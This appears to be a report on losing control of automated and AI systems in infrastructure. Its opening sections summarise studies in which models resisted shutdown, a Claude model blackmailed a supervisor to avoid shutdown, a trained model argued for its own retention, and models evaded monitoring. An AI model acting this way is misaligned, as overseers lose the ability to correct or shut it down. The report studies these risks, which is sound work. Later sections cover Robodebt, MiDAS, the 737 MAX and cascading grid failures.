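Most of the experimental evidence on shutdown concerns language models. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a task and announced a shutdown before they had finished. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs in the initial trials, which included no instruction to comply. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models nearly always complied under the same conditions.

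A fuller study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen leading models. As Thorstad describes it, each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would start a shutdown script. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

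Clearer instructions changed these results a great deal. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction specified that compliance took priority over every other instruction.

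These numbers suggest another explanation, that the models resisted because what they were told was ambiguous. The researchers had asked them to finish a set of problems and then announced a shutdown that would prevent it, without saying which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this explanation by making the shutdown request even clearer. When they told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to fetch problems, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model.

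The result is strong evidence against the idea that these models have a general drive to survive, since such a drive should not vanish when the user explains how to shut down. It is weaker evidence against the argument from instrumental goals, which does not assume such a drive. That argument holds that a system avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from completing its task, and the models in Palisade's test appear to have done roughly that. The practical question is whether clear instructions will keep working. If they do, a utility could give a shutdown rule priority over every other instruction. But if longer and harder training makes models pursue tasks more persistently, the rule may need to anticipate many other ways an agent could get around its operators. A maths test cannot show whether clear instructions will keep working, and Thorstad adds that no model in the study was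 doing anything harmful when the shutdown came.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Lynch and colleagues let a Claude 4 model read a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 could behave in such ways even after acknowledging that they were unethical.

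Ambiguous instructions explain the blackmail less well. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and described the replacement system as having the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion about the set-up each contributed. The scenario was also contrived, since few workplaces would present an agent with an imminent shutdown and a useful secret at the same time. The experiment shows that some models can behave this way, but not how often an operator should expect it in ordinary use.

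### Arguing against replacement

In a utility, a system might resist correction by recommending that it be kept running. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had deliberately trained to value its own continued operation. In one test, it worked as a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model recommended keeping itself available throughout the move, citing its knowledge of past problems and the risks of the transition. A separate judge model gave this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the assistant didn't refuse to do anything or deceive anyone.

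An assistant in a control room could give the same advice when staff ask for help planning its replacement. The advice might also be correct, because replacing control software during a cold winter is risky. A test therefore has to separate bias from good judgement. *Existential Indifference* (2026) explains how Migliarini and colleagues (2026) do this by swapping roles. A model has to decide whether a company should upgrade its software, once as the system already in use and once as the candidate to replace it. If the model invents transition costs when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement, the difference reveals a bias. A utility could use the same method with its own upgrade plans.

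Some models also act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research into this behavior, called "peer preservation", which was more common when models had information that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing a protective pattern from human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. In either case, if a company uses one AI agent to decide when to shut down another, the first might keep the second running when it should be shut down.

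Questionnaires give weaker evidence than tests of behaviour. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that more training on human feedback strengthened models' stated wish to avoid shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which describes these findings, used a similar forced choice between keeping a system running and stopping it. It cautions that choosing to keep the system running does not demonstrate an objective, a motive or an intention.

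### How strong is the experimental evidence?

The models in these experiments solved maths problems, read invented emails or answered questions about imaginary upgrades, and none of them ran real infrastructure. To assess how much such work can show, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies covering eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. For each study, three members of the team independently judged whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

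They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They gave the same rating to self-preservation, based on only a few studies or narrow settings, and to strategic deception, which had the most evidence. The evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) leaned slightly against it. No study scored highly on whether its findings would hold in real use.

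The review may overstate or understate the danger. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results, so the sample probably exaggerates the danger. But the review covers only models available up to mid-2025, which are considerably weaker than those of autumn 2026. It also leaves out cases in which people hand over decisions and gradually become unable to supervise them, which may be the more likely way to lose control of infrastructure.

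Huang and colleagues tried to predict failures instead of collecting examples of them. They tested 13 models on 29 tasks and multiplied three scores:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

Because the factors are multiplied, a low value on any one keeps the total low. A model that scored 0.8 on both motive and capability but 0.1 on evasion would get 0.064. Self-preservation and power-seeking both count towards motive. Huang and colleagues ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful objective, and counted a failure only if it achieved the objective without a monitoring model detecting it. Across the 13 models, the scores and the average failure rates had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.57 for individual models on individual scenarios.

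Capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, mainly because it was better at evading the monitor. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reasoned step by step were more capable than versions that did not, and also scored higher on misaligned motives. Huang and colleagues built each scenario from the same kinds of behaviour that their score measures, which makes the correlation less impressive. Short tests can still predict behaviour in longer, related simulations, which would save an operator time when comparing agents, but the correlation does not show how often any of them would fail in a control room.

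More realistic tests may be hard to arrange. Uuk and colleagues think that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to produce evidence that clearly carries over to real use. A utility could at least put an agent in a simulated control room, give it the permissions it would have at work and order it to hand over control during a fault. That would be closer to real conditions than a maths test, though an agent that recognised the simulation might behave differently on the live grid.

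## How correction fails when nothing resists it

A system with no goal of its own can still go uncorrected for years. The dispatch controller that leaves a valley short of power does nothing to protect itself, and its staff can switch it off. Whether they do depends on what they notice, how quickly they can act and what they would lose by switching it off. Safety engineers have a method for analysing such failures, and researchers have recently applied it to AI.

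### A method from safety engineering

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method for engineers. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe, then look for reasons why somebody or something might give it that way.

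The handbook's running example is the automatic brakes of an airliner. Leveson and Thomas argue that a command can be unsafe in only four ways, though each has variants, such as braking too weakly or on one side only. Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, since braking is dangerous during take-off but necessary after landing. The same four categories apply to people, and the last column of the table extends them to an imaginary dispatcher who has to correct a faulty grid controller.

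| How the action is unsafe | Automatic aircraft brakes | A dispatcher correcting a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing | Leaves the faulty controller running |
| Wrong action | Braking during take-off | Changes a setting that was not at fault |
| Too early or too late | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Takes over after the lines have overloaded |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Brakes release before the plane has slowed | Hands control back before anyone has fixed the fault |

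STPA is a worst-case method. Engineers using it must keep an unsafe command on the list of things to prevent even when a backup exists, because the backup might also fail. The list doesn't estimate how often these things happen.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. It examines the simplest arrangement, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system, and considers how AI could make each part of the control loop fail. Some of the scenarios involve a deceptive system with aims of its own, but many do not. For example, people may overestimate a system and give it work beyond its abilities, or fail to notice that conditions have changed from those it was trained for.

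Barrett and colleagues tested their own framework on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb plots in chat messages. The agency's supervisors could leave an inadequate agent in service, update it needlessly and introduce new errors, withdraw it too late, or reinstate it in the mistaken belief that it was now safe. Barrett and colleagues report that the method was straightforward to apply, but they did not try it on a real case or compare it with other methods. They also left managers and regulators out of the detailed analysis, which is a serious gap for public agencies, where the decision to keep a faulty system often comes from well above the operator.

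### When nobody steps in

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. These students took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong, so when the aid failed to report a problem, they missed it more often than students who had only the gauges to watch.

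Checking samples of a system's work is a partial remedy, and it works badly for rare errors. The supervisors in the bomb-plot example read some of the conversations that the agent did not flag. Suppose that it has missed 20 plots in a million unflagged conversations, and that the staff read 500 of them. The chance that they see even one missed plot is

1 − (1 − 20/1,000,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

So 99 times out of 100 the sample looks perfect, and the staff have no reason to act.

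Staff may also know about a fault and still leave the system running, because they depend on it. Barrett and colleagues describe several forms of dependence. A company may lose revenue during a shutdown, an essential service may stop, powerful investors may object, and managers who staked their reputation on the project may not want to see the problem. For infrastructure, the most important case is the one in which switching off causes the very outage that people want to avoid. As a rough rule, an operator should switch off a faulty system if

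harm per day × days until a replacement is ready > harm caused by switching off

Suppose a dispatch controller has a fault that does $2 million of harm a day, and a replacement is 90 days away, so waiting would cost $180 million. If trained dispatchers can take over by hand, switching the controller off might cost $20 million, and the operator should do so immediately. If the operator has let those dispatchers go and switching off would cause a regional blackout costing $1 billion, it is sensible to leave the fault in place. The mistake was made years earlier, when someone cut the staff and counted only the wages saved, so this can happen even if nobody is careless or deceived on the day. If the wait for a replacement were long enough, switching off would again be the better choice, but the region would lose a great deal either way.

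Dependence of this kind can build up in a single control room, without the society-wide loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. It is also one of the easier problems to measure in advance, because an operator can run the grid by hand for a few hours every month and see how well that works.

### When people make the wrong correction

Many of Skitka's students also made the opposite mistake by following an instruction from the aid that their other instruments showed was wrong. A control-room dispatcher who overrules a correct reading because a program disagrees with it has made an unsafe correction, and the log will record this as a human decision.

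Operators may also make wrong corrections because they have lost skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. In practice, this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so the person who takes over will be out of practice. The situation is also likely to be unusually difficult, since the automation would have handled an easy one.

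Bainbridge saw that the effect would be delayed. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have those skills, but their successors never learned them. A utility could therefore automate dispatch, see its staff handle every failure well for ten years, and wrongly conclude that the arrangement was safe. She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so that the operator takes over a plant already close to failure. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. A budget committee would find it hard to accept spending the most on operators who rarely intervene.

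Her argument rested on reasoning and the studies available in 1983, and some of it has weakened. Pilots and dispatchers can now practise rare failures in simulators. But this practice covers only failures that somebody has thought of, and a learned controller may fail in other ways.

People may also misunderstand what their correction will do. In the bomb-plot example, a supervisor adds one keyword to the agent's instructions, and the agent starts flagging far too much or becomes less accurate overall. An engineer who changes a constraint in a dispatch program can work out the effect from the formula, but a language model has no such formula, so people learn what each correction does partly by trying it on a live system.

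### When the correction comes too late

The harm that a fault does before anyone corrects it is roughly

harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to act)

Some systems make decisions faster than a person can review them. A program that adjusts generators every four seconds makes 900 decisions an hour. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each decision can check 30 an hour, or about 3% of them.

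Barrett and colleagues point out that people who cannot react in time have to act on predictions, and that their predictions about a complex AI system will probably be poor. Bainbridge had earlier argued that if a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall. This supervision works when bad results show up early, but fails with what Chin and colleagues call lagging indicators, measurements that show trouble only after it has happened. Deaths from cold are one example, since doctors may take weeks to record and count them.

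Deciding how to respond to a fault can take longer than noticing it. Thapa and colleagues expect confusion about whether a utility or its software supplier is responsible for a fault, and note that few organisations have procedures for incidents involving AI. Meanwhile, other programs may go on using the faulty output. If a wrong line rating has already been used in the next day's generator schedule, operators have to correct the schedule as well as the rating.

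Government decisions are slow enough for people to review, but there may be too many of them. If a computer produces several hundred thousand files a year, a benefits office that can check only 20,000 by hand is in the same position as the generator reviewer.

### When the correction ends too soon or lasts too long

Safeguards tend to look unnecessary when they work. Barrett and colleagues describe regulators and companies that relax a rule after a period without accidents, mistaking good luck for proof that there was no danger. A few quiet years are weak evidence of safety. If a grid without a certain safeguard had a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year, an operator who went without it would still have a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of three years without a disaster.

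Leveson observes that control usually decays gradually, as people grow complacent and their understanding of the system falls out of date, until an ordinary event exposes several weaknesses together. Investigators who address only that event do not stop the decay. Leveson recommends regular audits and a review of every change to find weaknesses before they cause an accident.

A correction can also fail because it is kept in place too long, which gets less attention than other failures. A grid operator might forbid exports to a neighbouring region during a shortage, which is reasonable for an evening. If nobody lifts the ban, the neighbour runs short the next day while the operator has power to spare. Keeping a grid under manual control too long causes a similar problem, because tired staff may run it worse than the repaired program would.

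### How an institution defends a metric

So far the people in charge have wanted to correct the fault. An institution may have reasons not to, and the measure it uses can supply them. Take an agency that has promised its government savings by recovering overpaid benefits. Its accounts show

measured savings = real overpayments recovered + money taken from people who owed nothing

Both terms raise the score, and each successful complaint lowers it, so anyone inside the agency who looks for errors is doing damage by the agency's own measure. The government may also have budgeted for the expected savings before the program starts, so stopping it would leave a shortfall that a minister has to explain. None of this involves the computer. Australia and the American state of Michigan both ran programs that fit this description.

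### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments in Australia. A royal commission led by the judge Catherine Holmes investigated it for nearly a year and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's preface and much of its overview, which describe how the scheme began. The 2015 budget included a package of measures expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly by matching welfare records against tax records.

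Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. If a recipient did not explain a difference between the two records, or agreed with the tax figure, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. It recorded an overpayment wherever this average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit.

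An invented case shows the error. A student works for half the year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claiming nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no income and correctly claims a benefit, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $300. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The calculation is then

debt = 13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $300) = $4,550

A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme added in many cases, brings the alleged debt to $5,005, although she owes nothing. The average is right only for people whose pay hardly changes. An expert who wrote a report for the commission said in The Conversation that such steady pay is unlikely for casual workers and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

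For years, the department had matched these records only to choose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files annually for a compliance officer to investigate. Robodebt applied the process to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and removed the officer from most of them. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. Letters went to old addresses and abandoned online accounts, and the department raised debts against people who did not reply. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. This saved money but also cut off complaints that might have alerted the department to the fault.

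According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* notes that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

Officials raised concerns about Robodebt before it started. Late in 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser warned that the resulting debts could be wrong. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that it would not, left out any mention of averaging and falsely claimed that the department would assess income as before. Compliance officers also struggled with the system. Community Legal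 Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the scheme continued even though numerous decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging and several oversight bodies held inquiries.

Under Robodebt, a tribunal decision corrected one person's debt but left the formula in use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, some of which show where information was getting lost. It asked for a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, publication of important first-level decisions, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. It also found that some people knew the scheme lacked a legal basis and used dishonesty and collusion to keep this from coming to light.

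A lawsuit forced the correction. Victoria Legal Aid backed a test case in the Federal Court, and in September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging, and SBS reports that the court found the method unlawful that year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The correction therefore came almost three years after the public outcry and five years after the first legal warning. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero.

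### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to process claims more cheaply and find people who had collected benefits they weren't entitled to. Results were again measured in money, since people found guilty of fraud had to repay the benefits with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

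MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and treated differences as possible fraud. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system also spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 a week for all 13, including the eight in which she reported no pay. MiDAS then sent her a short questionnaire asking, in effect, whether she had lied on purpose. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the file. Many people never saw the questionnaire because MiDAS sent it to online accounts they no longer used.

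Claimants, legal aid lawyers and a University of Michigan law clinic objected, and judges overturned findings on appeal. But claimants had only 30 days to appeal, and that deadline had often passed by the time they learned of the accusation from a missing tax refund. In 2016 the state's auditor general examined the agency and found that it had left most calls to its help line unanswered. Meanwhile, the agency's penalties brought in a great deal of money.

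A union, a legal centre and several claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the US Department of Labor also put pressure on the state. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, nearly two years after it had begun. It then reviewed its old decisions, and an early check of 22,427 automated findings showed that 93 per cent were wrong. The complete review, which ended in 2017, reversed about 85 per cent of some 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44 per cent of about 22,600 in which staff had taken part. The agency refunded around 21 million dollars, but the state's Supreme Court did not rule until 2022 that claimants could seek damages. A settlement of 20 million dollars followed.

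The 44 per cent figure deserves more attention than the better-known 93 per cent, because it suggests that human review helped a good deal but still left almost half of those accusations unsound. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not measure the effect of human review exactly, but it is evidence against the idea that a human signature makes an automated decision safe.

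Robodebt and MiDAS were simple automated systems, not advanced AI, and the averaging rule could be written in one sentence. They show that a crude program can harm hundreds of thousands of people for years while lawyers, judges and victims point out the error, so correction can fail even when no machine outwits anyone. They don't show how a capable AI system would behave, and neither harm was irreparable at the level of society, since lawsuits helped end both practices and both governments paid money back. Automation seems to have mattered even if the main cause was political. Officials who wanted the savings might have averaged incomes by hand, but they could hardly have done so 866,857 times, and an officer who had to telephone each person would have heard the same explanation over and over.

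A learned system could make legal review harder. Australian lawyers found the fault in 2014 by comparing a rule with a statute, but with a neural network they would have had no rule to compare. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that a public body audit such systems. Some Dutch cities already publish registers of their algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) used STPA to study one register's entry for Avola, a program that applies welfare law for caseworkers. Eight participants from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices helped identify hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision. The study was small and examined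 possible hazards; it found no actual victims. Still, a published rule would have helped a Robodebt recipient only if she could also reach someone with the power to change it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In transport, the whole sequence can take minutes. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software pushed the nose down even in level flight.

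Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could counter MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down, with a switch on the control column. MCAS then stopped for five seconds and pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Indonesian investigators found that the crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered it more than 20 times before losing control in October 2018. All 189 people on board died. In STPA's terms, the design ended the pilots' correct action too soon each time.

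Two switches that cut electrical power to the tail mechanism would have been a more lasting correction. A different crew had used them the evening before, when the same aircraft had the same fault and an extra pilot happened to be in the cockpit. The crew of Lion Air 610 did not find this solution, and Boeing had not described MCAS in their manual. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in its final report on the aircraft (2020), linked the omission to Boeing's commercial goal of letting airlines move pilots from the older 737 without simulator training. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a 2012 simulator test.

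After the first crash, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reminded pilots about the switches and let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 it estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the switches to cut the power. That stopped the faulty command but also disabled the electric motor they needed to bring the tail back, and at high speed they could not turn the wheel by hand. They appear to have restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. This is a small-scale example of dependence, because the pilots could not switch off the fault without losing a motor they needed.

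MCAS, too, was a simple program, not AI. It followed a few fixed rules, so engineers who examined them could predict exactly what it would do. The crashes show that trained and motivated people can fail to correct a fast, repeating action that they do not understand, even with the means to stop it within reach. They do not show that a learned controller would be more likely to behave this way. They may also be evidence about one company's safety assessment as much as about automation in general.

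Regulators grounded the whole fleet within days of the second crash, and Boeing's redesign of the software took until November 2020. The new version compares two sensors, pushes the nose down once per event instead of repeatedly, and cannot push harder than a pilot can counteract. The grounding was expensive but possible because airlines had other planes to fly. Few regions have that kind of spare capacity for their power grid.

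## How a local failure spreads, and what would make it a catastrophe

A controller that nobody corrects mostly harms the people it serves. Robodebt took money from welfare recipients for years but did not disrupt transport, and the fault in the 737 MAX never spread to another manufacturer's aircraft. To become a catastrophe, a failure would have to spread well beyond where it began, and the damage would have to outlast attempts to repair it.

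### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of how small failures grow in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system with two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, will have some serious accidents however careful its staff are. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few substitutes, so nobody has time to work out what is going wrong. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the design, not because they happen often.

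Other researchers thought he was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had few serious accidents despite having both properties. They credited the low accident rate to constant training, overlapping checks and letting junior staff halt an operation. All three cost money, so an operator that automates to save money may cut them first.

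Sharma and Pursiainen apply Perrow's idea to AI in infrastructure, where they expect many systems to be both distributed and tightly coupled. They say failures usually spread to other sectors from electricity and communications. Thapa and colleagues add that a physical failure may take hours to pass from one sector to another, which gives operators time to respond, while a failure in linked software can spread as fast as the software runs. They also acknowledge that evidence on AI-driven cascades is sparse, so most of the evidence below comes from failures of ordinary technology.

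### From line to line, and from sector to sector

When a transmission line switches off, the power it carried moves at once to the remaining lines. Suppose three identical lines each bring 60 megawatts into a city, and a cautious fixed rating allows 90 on each. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 megawatts each, which is within their rating. Grid rules normally require this kind of margin so that losing any one line doesn't overload another.

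Now suppose the operator switches to an AI estimate of line capacity, which gives 110 megawatts on a windy day. The operator can then send 70 down each line, because if one failed, the other two would carry 105 each. But the wind is weaker than the model estimated, and the true limit is 100. Nothing looks wrong while all three lines are working, since 70 is below the limit. When one line fails, the second overloads and disconnects, and the third is left with all 210 megawatts.

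How far a cascade goes depends on m, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If m is below 1, the average total, counting the first failure, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

The formula gives 2 failures when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the cascade may continue until no equipment is left to fail. Real failures are not all alike, so nobody can work out m from a grid map, but the formula explains why a grid can operate closer and closer to its limits for years without much visible change and then fail on a large scale.

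The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada followed this pattern. According to the final report of the US-Canada task force (2004), alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working and the staff did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of the utility's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off. The remaining lines took on the load until they too began to disconnect, and within minutes about 50 million people had no power. The alarm software was conventional, and the utility could have prevented the blackout by keeping its alarms working or cutting back the trees.

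The effects of a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 spread to the roads. A substation fire left 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that the outage caused a spike in these requests, and that the backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion.

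A help desk that copes with scattered requests can fail when they all arrive together. If staff can answer 600 requests an hour and 900 cars ask for help in the first hour, 300 cars are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them will wait another half hour. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area, and some stopped more than once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so freeing one car could mean moving another first.

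The stalled cars then affected emergency services. Waymo said the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled vehicles had obstructed emergency vehicles. San Francisco cites three events in its filing in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response.

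Stopping to request help is sensible when one car cannot determine how to proceed. It became a hazard because many cars did it within the same few hours. Critch and Russell described the same problem in their example of a million copies of a chatbot.

### The same fault in many places

The robotaxis also ran the same software, so they were likely to have trouble in the same situations. Thapa and colleagues see a similar risk if many infrastructure operators come to depend on one AI model or supplier.

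Suppose ten grid operators each use a forecasting model that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in an ice storm. If the models are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten operators use the same model, they share its flaws, and the chance is close to 1 per cent. The average number of failures is 0.1 either way, so a regulator who assesses the operators one at a time will find no difference. But when a shared model fails, the neighbours who would normally send spare power are short of it too.

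German engineers found a fault of this kind before it did any harm. Technical rules had required rooftop solar systems to switch off if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, slightly above Europe's normal 50. This was harmless while there were few such systems. By about 2011, there were so many that one modest disturbance could have disconnected several gigawatts of solar power at the same moment, possibly more than the reserves held for all of continental Europe. The government ordered grid operators to adapt more than 300,000 installations so that they would not all disconnect at once.

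In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update with a fault that nobody found in time. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it in little more than an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one by one.

A backup can share a fault with the main system. In January 2023 a damaged data file stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing safety notices to pilots, and the agency halted flights across the country. Moneycontrol's *FAA links computer outage to procedural error* reports, citing people familiar with the review, that the file had corrupted both the main system and its backup. In September 2025 two cut fibre-optic cables disabled both the primary and the secondary data paths serving air traffic control in Dallas,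 according to a letter from American Airlines' chief operating officer described in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

Reliability engineers allow for this with a factor β, the share of failures that hit both systems at once:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the chance that either one fails. If p is 1 per cent and the systems share nothing, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If only a tenth of failures are shared, both fail about eleven times as often. An AI controller whose backup is another copy of the same model has a β close to 1 for any mistake in the model itself.

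### Systems that react to one another

Automated systems can also cause trouble together when each works properly by itself, as the trading algorithms did in the flash crash of 2010. Suppose that n controllers all watch the same imbalance between supply and demand, and that at every step each one corrects half of it. Then

next imbalance = (1 − n/2) × present imbalance

If several controllers each correct half of the same power imbalance at the same time, the result depends on how many there are. One halves the imbalance at each step, and two remove it in a single step. Four overcorrect, so a shortage of 100 megawatts becomes a surplus of 100, then a shortage of 100 again, without end. With five, the swings grow, from a shortage of 100 to a surplus of 150 and then a shortage of 225. Each controller would still pass a test if tested alone. Grid engineers dealt with this long ago by designing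 the area control error so that each area corrects mainly its own imbalance, but a company that installs smart thermostats or batteries may not know what other companies' devices are doing.

Thapa and colleagues warn that protective AI systems placed close together could reinforce a disturbance in a similar way, instead of damping it.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated what happens as more grid operators adopt AI. Their RAND working paper adapts a model with two kinds of player. Generator operators choose how much power to produce and try to keep costs low. Load aggregators, which buy power on behalf of customers, choose how much demand to take on and earn money from it. All of them lose if supply and demand do not match. Leaving out power lost in the wires, the paper measures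 the performance of the whole grid as

welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |demand − supply|

where λ is a large penalty. At each step, the program cuts some operators off from the network at random and picks one operator to reconsider its choice. An operator that is still connected chooses among its options with probabilities that rise steeply with the payoff, so it usually picks a good one but occasionally a bad one. The researchers let operators with AI choose from every possible action, while those without it could consider only actions close to their current one.

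The tests covered one, three, six, ten and twelve AI adopters of each kind, and six of one kind only. Each setting had 50 runs of 1,000 steps. The best score in any run was about zero.

| Setting | What happened | Approximate welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One adopter of each kind | Slow, steady improvement | −15,000 on average at the end |
| Three of each | Faster improvement, fairly stable | −16,000 on average at the end |
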